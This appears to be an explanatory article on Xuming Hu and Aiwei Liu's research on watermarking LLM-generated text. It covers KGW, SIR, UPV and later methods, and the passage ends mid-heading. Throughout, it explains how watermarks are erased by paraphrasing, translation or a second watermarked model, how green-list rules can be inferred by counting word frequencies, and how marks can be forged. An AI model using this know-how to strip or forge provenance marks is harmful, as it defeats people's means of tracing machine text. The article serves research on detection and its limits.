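# Xuming Hu and Aiwei Liu's work on watermarking text generated by language models

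## What problem were these papers meant to solve, and how does a text watermark work?

A text watermark is a statistical signal hidden in a language model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a program that knows the rule behind it can detect it and so identify the model's output. In the second half of 2023 a group led by Aiwei Liu, then a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, posted three papers on the technique. Xuming Hu is a co-author of all three.

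*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes UPV, which uses one neural network to mark text and another to detect the mark. Liu, Pan and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2023 as *A Private Watermark for Large Language Models*. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes SIR, which ties the mark to the meaning of the preceding text. Both methods build on KGW, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in January 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the field.

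| Paper | Venue | Authors, in order |
|---|---|---|
| UPV | ICLR 2024 | Liu, Pan, Hu, Shu'ang Li, Wen, King, Yu |
| SIR | ICLR 2024 | Liu, Pan, Hu, Meng, Wen |
| Survey | *ACM Computing Surveys* 57(2) | Liu and Pan (equal first authors), Lu, Jingjing Li, Hu, Zhang, Wen, King, Xiong, Yu |

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the main machine-learning conferences. The computer-science bibliography dblp dates the survey's journal issue to 2025 in its entry *Xuming Hu*. According to Liu's CV from about late 2024, Lijie Wen supervised his doctorate, and Liu worked on UPV and the survey while visiting Irwin King's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Hu also took his doctorate at Tsinghua. He is an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), where he works on natural language processing and large language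 models.

### What the authors wanted watermarks for

In the UPV paper, Liu and colleagues name two risks of fluent machine writing: a flood of false information online and copyright infringement of creative works. They conclude that machine-written text needs to be detected and tagged. The survey adds a third concern, protecting models from being copied. In model extraction, a rival asks a proprietary model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. If the answers carry a watermark, the new model may pick it up in training, which gives the owner evidence of where the training text came from. A watermark does much less to protect the copyright of novelists and journalists, because it marks text as a model's output and doesn't show whose books the model learned from.

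The clearest case for watermarks as a defence against misuse is in an appendix to the SIR paper. Liu and colleagues distinguish unintentional misuse, where a model produces falsehoods nobody asked for (hallucination), from intentional misuse, where a person sets out to deceive. Against hallucination they point to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output, and safety alignment, which trains a model to behave acceptably. They expect both to be less effective against a deliberate deceiver, so they want a way to recognise machine-written text once it is in circulation. The argument has a gap, because a deliberate deceiver also has the strongest reason to remove the watermark or use a model without one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already conceded that an attacker with an equally strong unwatermarked model would not need the watermarked one.

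Liu and Hu used the same division in a tutorial at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, in July 2024, with Qiang Sheng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The tutorial, *Preventing and Detecting Misinformation Generated by Large Language Models* (2024), first covers prevention (better training data, looking facts up, safety alignment), then detection after the text has been generated. Watermarking had twenty minutes in the detection half, separate from the sessions on judging whether a claim is false. Liu gave the watermarking talk and also stood in for Hu, who couldn't attend because of a visa problem.

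The obvious alternative to a watermark is a classifier, a model trained on human and machine writing to guess which kind a new text is. It needs no cooperation from whoever runs the language model, which is a large practical advantage. Liu and colleagues raise two objections in the SIR appendix: a classifier's results are hard to interpret, and its accuracy should fall as models write better. Researchers disagreed about the second point at the time. The UPV paper cites both Chakraborty and colleagues, who held that good detectors remain possible given enough data, and Sadasivan and colleagues, who expected detectors' accuracy to fall towards chance.

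Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, also raise a concern about fairness, since detectors' false alarms can disproportionately affect groups such as non-native speakers. In their tests, a KGW watermark held up better under attack than a detector based on the probabilities a model assigns to a text, and better than one that searches a database of everything the model had written. All of this evidence dates from 2023, so it explains why Hu and Liu chose watermarks but is a poor guide to how today's classifiers compare.

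### How KGW marks a text and finds the mark

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it takes in the prompt and the text so far, and gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The software then picks the next token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the most likely one, adds it to the text and starts again.

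KGW intervenes between the logits and the pick. In its basic form each step runs like this:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed scrambling rule, converts the previous token into a number. An operator who wants to keep the rule private mixes in a secret key.
2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The same previous token always gives the same split.
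3. The software adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. Softmax and the choice of token go ahead as usual.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a stricter version that banned red tokens outright. But some words have no substitute. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", which a ban may forbid. The bonus favours green tokens but still allows red ones. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, if many words would fit and the green ones hold half of the probability, the bonus raises their share to 88%. If a single red token holds 99% of the probability, it is still chosen about 93% of the time. The signal is therefore concentrated in the open-ended parts of a text, and there is hardly any in passages where few other words would fit, such as a line of code or a memorised quotation.

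Detection needs neither the model nor the prompt. The detector applies the same hash rule, rebuilds the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the rule should hit green about γT times in T tokens, with a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). The z-score is the distance of the actual count above that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

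Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, and γ is 0.5. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.24. The detector flags the text because z is above 4, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use. Unmarked text should exceed that threshold about three times in 100,000. For the same share of green tokens, z rises with length. At 65% green, a 100-token text has a z of only 3, below the threshold, while a 400-token text has a z of 6.

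They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, by having it continue news texts for about 200 tokens. With a bonus of δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the continuations contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The detection rate fell to 76.7% with a bonus of 1 and rose to 99.6% with a bonus of 5, although a larger bonus pushes the model further from the words it would otherwise have chosen. The detector raised no false alarms, but each run had only about 500 texts, far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of three in 100,000.

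That rate matters because wrongly flagging a human author can do more harm than missing a marked text, as Liu and colleagues note in the survey. Even at three in 100,000, a service that checked a million human texts would flag about thirty. The formula also treats each token as independent evidence, which is wrong when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name twenty times gets twenty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore advise counting each repeated pair only once.

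A high z-score rejects the hypothesis that the text was written with "no knowledge of the red list rule", which in practice means that the text carries the model's watermark. KGW detects only whether a watermark is present, so the score does not identify the person who used the model. Encoding a date or a user's identity in the text takes a different kind of scheme. The score also does not measure whether the text is true, since an accurate summary and an invented news story from the same model carry the same watermark. A high score shows that the model wrote the text only if nobody else has the rule, because anyone who has it can choose green words on purpose. UPV addresses this problem. A low score may mean that a person or an unwatermarked model wrote the text, or that the text is too short, too predictable or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected.

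### Why the size of the window matters

The window size is the number of consecutive tokens, including the one being tested, that determine whether that token is green. Basic KGW uses the current token and the one before it, so its window size is two and it is labelled KGW-2. KGW-4 uses the current token and the three before it. KGW-1 uses only the current token, so the same green list applies to all text. In the SIR paper, Liu and colleagues define k in one place as the number of preceding tokens, but in another k also counts the current token. Only the second definition fits their description of KGW-1 as a global list.

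A watermark with a small window survives editing well. If somebody replaces a word in a KGW-1 text, no other token changes colour. In KGW-2, the next token also gets a new green list, and larger windows affect more tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider the case of five preceding tokens, a window of six. One replacement then changes the green lists for the next five positions and, with γ at 0.5, adds 2.5 red tokens on average. They call this attack amplification and suggest looking back only two or three tokens.

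KGW-2 still takes a lot of editing to erase. Suppose a 1,000-token text written under the strict version starts with every token green. An attacker who knows the rule and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, which leaves z at about 6.3. Watermarks with wider windows are easier to erase. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite watermarked texts from LLaMA-7B, another open model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 59% of the rewritten KGW-1 texts, 53.5% of the KGW-2 texts and 22.5% of the KGW-4 texts.

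A small window makes the watermark's rule easier to discover. Under KGW-1, green words are more common than in ordinary writing, and anyone with enough marked text can find them by counting. Under KGW-2, an attacker has to repeat the count for each possible preceding token, and every further token in the window multiplies the work by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 colours to learn for KGW-1, 2.5 billion combinations for KGW-2 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for KGW-4. These figures overstate the protection somewhat, since an attacker can achieve a lot by learning only the common words.

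Liu and colleagues call resistance to edits *attack robustness* and resistance to this kind of inference *security robustness*. They regard attack robustness as worthless without security robustness, because a user who has learned the rules can easily edit the watermark away.

The smallest windows also give the detector less evidence. It should count each repeated combination only once, and a scheme that looks back one token or none produces fewer distinct combinations. *AutoMark* (2026), a paper on using automated research to find better watermarks, notes that this loss can offset the gain in robustness.

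The trade-off can be eased. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already proposed a variant in which a token's colour depends on the token itself and just one of the h tokens before it, chosen by a pseudo-random rule. Changing one of those h tokens then has only a 1/h chance of affecting the later token's colour, and an outsider cannot easily tell which earlier token was used. In SIR, Liu and colleagues dropped the window of exact tokens and used the meaning of the preceding text to determine the green list.

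## Can a watermark based on meaning survive rewriting?

A paraphrase changes the words of a passage but keeps most of its meaning, so a green list that depends on meaning should stay much the same. In Liu and colleagues' tests of SIR, the watermark survived most paraphrases. Researchers, including some from the same group, later found that the watermark often does not survive translation or rewriting by another watermarked model.

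### How SIR chooses its green list

SIR runs two extra networks beside the language model. Each step goes like this:

1. An embedding model reads the text generated so far and produces a semantic embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Similar texts get similar numbers. Liu and colleagues used Compositional-BERT, a small model tuned for judging how alike two sentences are.
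2. A small trained network, the watermark model, turns the embedding into a score for every token. A final squashing step pushes nearly all the scores to +1 (green) or −1 (red).
3. The software multiplies the scores by δ and adds them to the logits, and the rest of the step is the same as in KGW.

SIR subtracts δ from the scores of red tokens, whereas KGW leaves them unchanged. The gap between green and red is therefore 2δ, so a δ of 1 in SIR has the same effect as a bonus of 2 in KGW.

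Two shortcuts reduce the computation the method needs. The watermark model produces only 1,000 scores, and a fixed random table assigns every token in the vocabulary to one of them. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 32 tokens share each score and always have the same colour. The software also updates the green list only every five to ten tokens, because a few more words rarely change what a passage is about.

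The watermark model learns its task by minimising two penalties, or losses. The similarity loss makes similar texts produce similar green lists. It uses cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite lists of numbers to 1 for lists that match in direction. For each pair of training texts, the target similarity of their green lists is:

target = tanh(20 × (similarity of the two embeddings − average similarity))

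The tanh function maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues report an average embedding similarity of 0.45. With that average, two texts with a similarity of 0.55 have a target of 0.96, meaning almost identical green lists, while two texts with a similarity of 0.35 have a target of −0.96, meaning almost opposite lists. Embedding models usually give texts similarities between 0 and 1, so without this stretching the green lists would be too similar, and an attacker could learn one list that approximates them all.

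The normalization loss balances the lists by pushing the scores in each one to sum to zero, which makes about half the vocabulary green. It does the same for each token across all texts, so that no token is green more often than red and counting tokens reveals less. It also keeps the scores equal in size, since a single very large score could force an unsuitable token into the text.

Training does not reach these targets exactly. For very similar embeddings, the lists had a similarity above 0.8. When the lists contain only +1 and −1, a similarity of 0.8 means that 90% of tokens keep their colour.

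The detector repeats the embedding and scoring at each position and averages the scores of the tokens that actually appear. Unmarked text should average about zero. If a 200-token text averages 0.30, its green tokens outnumber its red ones by 60, so 130 tokens, or 65%, are green. These are the same counts as in the earlier KGW example, and they give the same z-score, 0.30 × √200 = 4.24. In one of the paper's examples, a news story averaged 0.77 before GPT-3.5 rewrote it and 0.41 afterwards, so the green share fell from about 88% to 70%.

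Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an edit can move the average. For a text of N tokens:

change in score ≤ (number of altered tokens + L × total shift in the embeddings at the unaltered tokens) / N

The formula treats each altered token as losing its whole score. L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the embedding. The formula reflects the idea that an edit weakens the watermark only slightly if it changes few words and preserves the meaning. It is a weak guarantee, however, because L may be very large. The squashing step multiplies the watermark model's output by 1,000 before applying tanh, so a tiny shift in the embedding can flip the colour of a token whose score is near zero. The normalization loss reduces this danger by keeping scores away from zero, but only experiments can show by how much.

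### How well it survived paraphrasing

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the first 30 tokens of texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and had it write 200 more. They then had two systems rewrite the results: GPT-3.5, and DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with settings for how much to change the wording and the order. They chose each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. With tokens picked at random from the model's probabilities, the detectors caught these shares of the watermarked texts:

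| Method | Unedited | GPT-3.5 | DIPPER, new wording | DIPPER, new wording and some reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW-1 | 96.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% | 76.5% |
| KGW-2 | 100% | 53.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| KGW-4 | 100% | 22.5% | 22.0% | 15.0% |
| SIR | 100% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 87.5% |

SIR's advantage over KGW-4 is large and consistent, but its lead over KGW-1 is less certain. The rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 texts per test, so the five-point gap in the third column could be chance. When the model used beam search, which looks for a likely sequence instead of picking tokens at random, KGW-1 did better than SIR after every rewrite (89.0% against 80.5% when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting). Liu and colleagues claim only that SIR is comparable to KGW-1, which they regard as close to the best that a watermark of this type can do.

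Watermarks were much easier to detect in longer rewritten texts. After GPT-3.5 had rewritten the texts, SIR's F1 score was 78.4 at 50 tokens, 87.5 at 100, 92.2 at 300 and 98.7 at 600. KGW-1's scores were almost the same, rising from 77.3 to 98.9, while KGW-4 reached only 82.1 at 600 tokens.

Two smaller tests show that SIR's dependence on context can help or hurt it. When synonyms replaced words without regard to the surrounding sentence, SIR did about as well as KGW-2. When a language model chose synonyms that fit the context, SIR came close to KGW-1 because the embedding changed less. But when 150 watermarked tokens were placed among 600 human-written ones on a different subject, SIR's F1 score was 88.1, compared with 91.8 for KGW-1. The surrounding text had changed the embeddings and therefore the green lists, which cannot happen under KGW-1.

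The embedding model slows generation. With LLaMA-7B, producing 200 tokens took 7.23 seconds instead of 5.76, about a quarter longer. Running the two models in parallel cut this to 5.81 seconds.

### How hard the rules are to infer

Liu and colleagues tested security robustness with a method from Sadasivan and colleagues that compares word frequencies. They examined 181 common words in 2,000 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each. They guessed that a word was green if it appeared more often in these texts than in ordinary writing. More accurate guesses meant that the watermark was less secure.

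Across mixed subjects, SIR was nearly as hard to decode as KGW-4. Within a narrow subject, such as articles about animals, it became somewhat easier to decode, though still harder than KGW-3. This is expected from SIR's design, because texts on one subject have similar embeddings and therefore similar green lists, so the frequencies add up instead of cancelling out.

This test covers one simple attack with a limited supply of text. A more capable attacker might collect far more text on one subject, or use an embedding model to group passages by meaning more finely than the paper's subject labels. Liu and colleagues consider counting the possible rules instead, as one can for KGW, but they acknowledge that many of SIR's rules overlap because contexts often have nearly the same meaning. They therefore have no estimate of how many distinct rules an attacker would need to learn.

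Hu, Liu and their colleagues conclude that SIR "successfully addresses" the trade-off between attack robustness and security robustness. In their later survey, they say that semantic hashing, the family of methods that includes SIR, only mitigates it. The evidence better supports the survey's view. SIR resists rewriting because many similar texts share roughly the same green list, but this also gives an attacker more examples of each list to study.

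### False alarms on unfamiliar text

KGW's false-alarm formula relies on a hash function that assigns colours effectively at random, whatever the text is about. SIR assigns colours using a network trained on Wikipedia articles. Liu and colleagues write that "no guarantee can be provided" for unmarked text, and give text unlike the training data as an example. Repeated words can also inflate SIR's score, because a word usually keeps its colour within a passage.

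An operator can instead set the threshold by measuring the error rate on sample text, as Liu and colleagues did, but that rate holds only for similar text. The 1% rate in their main comparison is also far too high for many uses. It is more than 300 times the rate that KGW's usual threshold should give.

### Translation

Liu joined a group led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University to test whether watermarks carry over into other languages. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave SIR a multilingual embedding model and generated English texts with two language models, Baichuan-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. They then used GPT-3.5 to translate the texts into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Translation changed the strength of SIR's watermark by an average of 90% of its original value on Baichuan and 84% on LLaMA-2. KGW did slightly worse, at 93% and 90%.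 The watermarks did not clearly survive better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, even though French and German are more closely related to English.

They also tested summaries and answers that Baichuan wrote in Chinese and GPT-3.5 translated into English. They measured AUC, the probability that the detector scores a watermarked text higher than an unwatermarked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. SIR scored 0.67 and KGW 0.61.

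Zhiwei He and colleagues identify two conditions for a watermark to survive translation. A passage and its translation must produce the same green list, and a word and its translation must have the same colour. SIR with a multilingual embedding model partly meets the first condition but not the second, since it gives "house" and "maison" unrelated colours.

X-SIR, their extension of SIR, links tokens that a bilingual dictionary lists as translations of each other. Tokens connected by these links form a cluster, and the watermark model gives the whole cluster one score. Compared with SIR, X-SIR raised the detection rate by an average of 45 percentage points and the AUC by 0.22 in tests with Chinese and Japanese. It also did slightly better after paraphrasing within English.

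X-SIR's improvement depends on the dictionary and the model's vocabulary. Dictionaries contain whole words, so X-SIR leaves word fragments unlinked. It also did not reduce the average loss of watermark strength for French and German, which Baichuan's vocabulary covers less well than Chinese and Japanese. Zhiwei He and colleagues say that X-SIR does not solve the problem.

### Rewriting by a second watermarked model

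In SIR's own tests, the models that rewrote the text added no watermark of their own. In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024), including SIR co-author Lijie Wen, examined what happens when the rewriting model does add one. They watermarked texts of up to 128 tokens from LLaMA-2-13B and had the same model paraphrase them, with or without a second watermark.

At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the SIR watermark in 87.9% of the original texts and in 59.1% after an ordinary paraphrase. When the paraphraser added its own KGW watermark, the detector found SIR in 55.7% of the texts with a bonus of 2 and in 12.5% with a bonus of 5. At a bonus of 5, the KGW watermark was detectable in 96.7% of the texts. The paraphraser favours its own green words, which are green under the first model's rule only by chance.

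Luo and colleagues call this watermark collision, and it can happen without bad intent. If several companies watermark their models, a person who drafts a letter with one and polishes it with another may overwrite the first watermark without knowing that either exists. The strong setting also made the text less natural by the paper's measure, so a company might choose a lower bonus, which would do less damage to an earlier watermark.

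SIR did worse in the same paper when text was translated into French and back with no second watermark. Its detection rate fell to 5.6%, compared with 44.8% for KGW. This is hard to reconcile with SIR's small lead over KGW in the translation tests by He and colleagues. The two groups used different translators and models, and SIR's performance evidently depends a good deal on those choices.

### How SIR compares with later methods

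Researchers still use SIR as a baseline in 2026, so people with no stake in its success have tested it. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) has the broadest comparison. They generated 200-token texts with Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, paraphrase or translate them. They set the detection thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on unedited English text, so the false positive rate on rewritten text may differ. DEW is their own method, Dual-Embedding Watermarking, at the stronger of its two settings.

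| Method | Unedited | Paraphrased | In German | In French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW-4 | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| DEW | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

SIR's central result holds up. It detects about three times as many paraphrased texts as KGW-4, and more than DEW. When Schäfer and colleagues set the thresholds on human writing instead of the model's own unmarked text, SIR's detection rate rose to 73.3%, the highest of the eleven methods they tested. It also came first in three of four DIPPER tests. X-SIR improves on SIR much less in German and French than it did in Chinese and Japanese.

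DEW drops the trained watermark model. It computes one embedding for the context and one for each candidate token, scrambles both with a secret key, and uses their similarity as the token's bonus or penalty. Tokens with similar meanings get similar scores, which extends the idea behind X-SIR without a dictionary. Schäfer and colleagues also tested the context and token embeddings separately, at DEW's weaker setting. With only the context embedding, DEW detected 57.0% of paraphrased texts but 4.3% of German translations. With both embeddings, it detected 35.2% and 43.8%. The meaning of the context, which SIR already uses, seems to be enough to detect paraphrases, while detecting translations also requires the meaning of the individual words.

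SIR did less well on quality and speed in these tests. GPT-4o-mini compared watermarked and unwatermarked versions of each text. The unwatermarked version won more often, by 26 percentage points for SIR, the worst result of any method, and by 11 points for KGW. Liu and colleagues had found SIR's text slightly better than KGW's, but they used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to another language model. Bland or repetitive writing can score well on it. In the public implementation that Schäfer and colleagues used, SIR also nearly doubled generation time, from 3.8 to 7.2 seconds.

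SIR does worse in tests by Ai and He (2026), who propose a method called PASA. After DIPPER rewrote the texts with heavy reordering, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 29.0% for SIR and 53.8% for PASA. When OPT-2.7B did the paraphrasing, the rates were 59.5% and 91.5%. PASA sorts the vocabulary into four clusters by meaning. A secret key and the clusters of the last few tokens determine which cluster the next token should come from, and the model then picks a token within it. Averaged over the random draws, this leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, whereas SIR always shifts them.

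However, PASA still involves a tradeoff in window size. When Ai and He widened the window from three tokens to eight, detection after heavy word replacement fell from 72.4% to 15.1%. But a window of three with four clusters allows only 64 contexts, so an attacker has few rules to learn.

Reordering sentences is a problem for any watermark that depends on the preceding text, because moving a sentence changes the context of what follows. In *SAMark* (2026), whether a sentence counts as green depends only on its own meaning. *SemField*, by Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), goes further and scores the document as a whole. For each sentence, it generates 64 candidates and keeps the one that moves the sum of the sentence embeddings furthest in a secret direction. A sum does not depend on order, so shuffling intact sentences leaves the score unchanged. Across unedited text and four kinds of paraphrase,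 the method's two versions averaged 88% to 90% detection at a 1% false positive rate. The best of twelve earlier methods, which included SIR, reached 78% to 82%, depending on the model. The drawback of *SemField* is that the model writes 64 sentences for every one it keeps.

None of these methods helps when users run the model on their own computers, because they can switch off the watermarking software. SIR is especially easy to leave out, since its embedding model is a separate program. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) build a similar rule into the model's final layer, where the model's internal representation of the context selects from a fixed set of green lists. They detected at least 99% of unedited texts at a 1% false positive rate. The developer has to keep the original final layer private, so the method cannot protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

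## Can anyone be allowed to check for a watermark without being able to fake it?

A company that publishes its KGW detector also has to publish the secret key, and with that key anyone can forge the company's watermark. SIR has the same weakness, because its detector runs the watermark model that marks the text.

Keeping the key private prevents forgery but leaves the company as the only party able to test a text. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to let others test too. Someone checking a summary of their medical records may not want to send it to the company, and a company accused in court of generating a harmful text should not be the one to test it. UPV is meant to let outsiders run the detector without learning how to add the watermark.

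### How UPV marks and detects text

UPV replaces KGW's hash rule with a small trained network, the generator. Each step goes like this:

1. The language model scores the possible next tokens, and the software keeps the leading candidates (20 in the main sampling tests).
2. For each candidate, an embedding network converts the candidate and the four tokens before it into five lists of 64 numbers. It sees only the tokens' ID numbers in binary, so meaning plays no part, unlike in SIR.
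3. A second network reads the five lists together and labels the candidate green or red.
4. The software adds δ to the logits of the green candidates, as in KGW.

Liu and colleagues trained the generator on 5,000 random examples, half of them green, so that it would label about half of all tokens green. The generator has only 43,000 parameters and added about one millisecond to the 30 that GPT-2 needed for each token.

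The public detector is a separate network, an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running summary. It classifies the whole text as watermarked or not, without labelling individual tokens. It was trained on 10,000 random token sequences. The generator coloured the tokens in each one, and the sequence counted as watermarked if its z-score passed a threshold. Because random sequences have no subject, the detector should in theory work equally well on text about any subject.

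The generator and detector share an embedding network, which stays frozen while the detector trains. Publishing the detector therefore reveals that part of the generator, but not the part that turns five embeddings into a colour.

UPV's security depends on a claimed asymmetry between the two networks. Anyone with the generator can colour every token, count the green ones and work out the text's label, but recovering the colours from labels is much harder. With a threshold of 3, a positive result for a 200-token text means that at least 122 tokens are green, but doesn't reveal which ones. An attacker would have to combine the results for many texts to recover the colours, and each colour depends on five tokens.

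Changing a token in the middle of a text can alter five colours, but changing the last token would otherwise alter only its own. A user who could see the detector's confidence score might then learn that colour from the change in the score. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the text as circular, so the first four tokens take their colours partly from the last ones, and a change at the end also affects five colours. This makes the score harder to interpret, but it still depends on the colours.

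### How well the detector worked

Liu and colleagues tested UPV on 200-token continuations from GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, using two collections of text and two ways of picking tokens. The public detector's F1 scores ranged from 97.5 to 99.8. Counting green tokens directly with the generator gave 98.5 to 100, so the public detector was nearly as accurate. Removing the shared embeddings lowered the detector's F1 by an average of 72 points, and letting the detector adjust them during training lowered it by 11 points.

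The detector wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of human texts. Each test used only 500 human texts, too few to establish a very low false positive rate. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The z-score formula did not predict the rate accurately either. For GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 1, which about 16% of unmarked texts should exceed by chance, but far fewer did. In the LLaMA-7B test, human texts had z-scores centred near −1 instead of 0, which suggests that the false positive rate depends on how the trained generator happens to colour ordinary prose.

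Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test in *VOW*, a paper on a rival method. UPV's public detector flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts, or about one in 570. A version of KGW set to allow ten false alarms per million produced exactly ten. UPV has no comparable setting, because no formula links its detector's cut-off to a false positive rate.

Luan and colleagues also found that UPV slowed generation and raised perplexity more than the original paper reported. It took 361 milliseconds per token, compared with 25 for the unmarked model, because the version they ran coloured the whole vocabulary instead of a few candidates. Perplexity rose from 5.1 without a watermark to 25.5 with one. UPV had a smaller effect on useful work, lowering accuracy on school maths problems from 81.1% to 79.0%.

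### Is UPV unforgeable?

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of recovering the generator's rule. In one, they trained a copy of the generator on the detector's outputs for 10,000 random sequences. The copy became less accurate as the window grew, until its F1 score fell to 50, no better than guessing. Beyond a certain point, more training data helped only slightly. The other method compared word frequencies, as in the tests of SIR, and worked only for small windows. The most common preceding token, "the", accounts for 4% of text, but the most common sequence of four tokens accounts for only 0.008%, so an attacker sees few examples of any one context. They also generated text from imperfect copies of the rule and found that forgery succeeded only when the copy's F1 score was above 90.

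These results show that two particular attacks failed, not that others would. Fairoze and colleagues describe UPV and similar trained schemes as "entirely empirical", with no formal guarantees. The attacks were also modest for a threat model that allows unlimited queries. A forger may not need the rule at all, since finding one suitable text that the public detector accepts is enough. Liu and colleagues did not report testing an attack that adjusts a text directly against the detector's output.

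UPV's default window is five tokens, but Liu and colleagues report rewriting tests only for windows of one and two, where the watermarking rule is easiest to recover. They therefore don't show that any single version of UPV resists both rewriting and forgery. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the public detector's F1 score fell by 6.7 points on average, to between 89.2 and 96.4. In these tests it also wrongly flagged between 4.6% and 18.0% of the unmarked texts, far more than in the main experiment.

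Luan and colleagues found that UPV still detected more than 85% of sufficiently long texts with 30% of the eligible words swapped for synonyms. When GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, paraphrased the texts, UPV's detection rate approached zero at longer lengths. None of the other watermarks in the comparison remained reliably detectable either.

UPV's threat model also treats removal and forgery inconsistently. It assumes that forgers have the detector but that people trying to remove the watermark do not, because they could then keep trying until the detector stopped flagging the text. But UPV is meant to make the detector public, so by the paper's own reasoning, its results for rewritten text do not apply to a determined user with the public detector.

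### Signatures in place of trained networks

Fairoze and colleagues use a digital signature, which a private key creates and a public key checks. The model writes a short opening passage normally, and the software signs it. The model then continues in short blocks, and the software regenerates each block until its hash matches the next bit or two of the signature. A reader with the public key recovers the signature from the hashes and checks it against the opening passage.

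When a block has only one plausible wording, the software may be unable to match the next bit. An error-correcting code makes the signature recoverable even if a few bits are wrong.

This scheme comes with a proof that anyone who produced an accepted text without copying from a genuine one would also have broken the signature method, which cryptographers consider infeasible. However, a text counts as copied in the proof if it shares even a short run of characters with genuine output (16 or 32 in the tests), so the proof does not rule out a largely new text that contains a short copied phrase. In their survey, Liu and colleagues raise the related objection that public verification relies on features of the text, which a forger may be able to exploit.

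The signature also needs a long text, about 1,000 tokens in the most compact versions and 2,000 in another, which is longer than many chatbot answers. UPV works on texts of 200 tokens. The signature scheme guarantees detection only if a long run of text stays unchanged. Luan and colleagues detected 97.4% of unedited 1,000-token texts, but replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signature.

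The two groups got different results on quality. Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate news-style text and found no clear difference from unmarked writing. Luan and colleagues found that accuracy on maths problems fell from 81.1% to 1.4%. The guarantee that the watermark leaves text unchanged assumes that every block can be worded in many ways, which is often untrue of a calculation.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) explain in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that a standard signature is meant to fail if a single character changes, whereas a robust watermark should survive small changes. They define forgery more loosely, as producing text that the detector accepts but that is far from everything the model wrote. Their scheme applies a robust signature to a special hash of each block of text and embeds that signature in the next block. The hash lets the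 detector check whether a later version of the block is still close to the original.

Lin and colleagues prove that this works for substitutions, but their guarantee does not cover inserting or deleting a word, which shifts everything after it. In the public version, the share of symbols an editor can change must also shrink as the blocks get longer. The work is theoretical and does not show that the method would be practical for ordinary chatbot text.

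### When the mark outlasts the meaning

A watermark that survives small edits also survives those that change the text's meaning. Suppose a 200-token UPV text contains 150 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 7.07. Replacing "safe" with "dangerous" changes one token, if each word is a single token, and affects at most five colours. In the worst case, 145 green tokens remain and the z-score is 6.36. A detector would still attribute the text to the model, although the model did not generate the altered claim. An attacker needs neither the key nor the detector for this kind of forgery.

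Making the watermark more fragile would prevent some of these cases but would also make it easier to remove. Lin and colleagues instead separate detection from attribution. Detection means establishing that a text derives from a model's output, while attribution means deciding whether the model's owner should answer for the current version. Their detector can recover the original wording of a watermarked passage, so a reader can see what somebody changed. They doubt that any single measure of similarity could automate attribution, since a one-word edit that corrects an error may leave the text as close to the original as one that makes it libelous.

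### Checking through a private service

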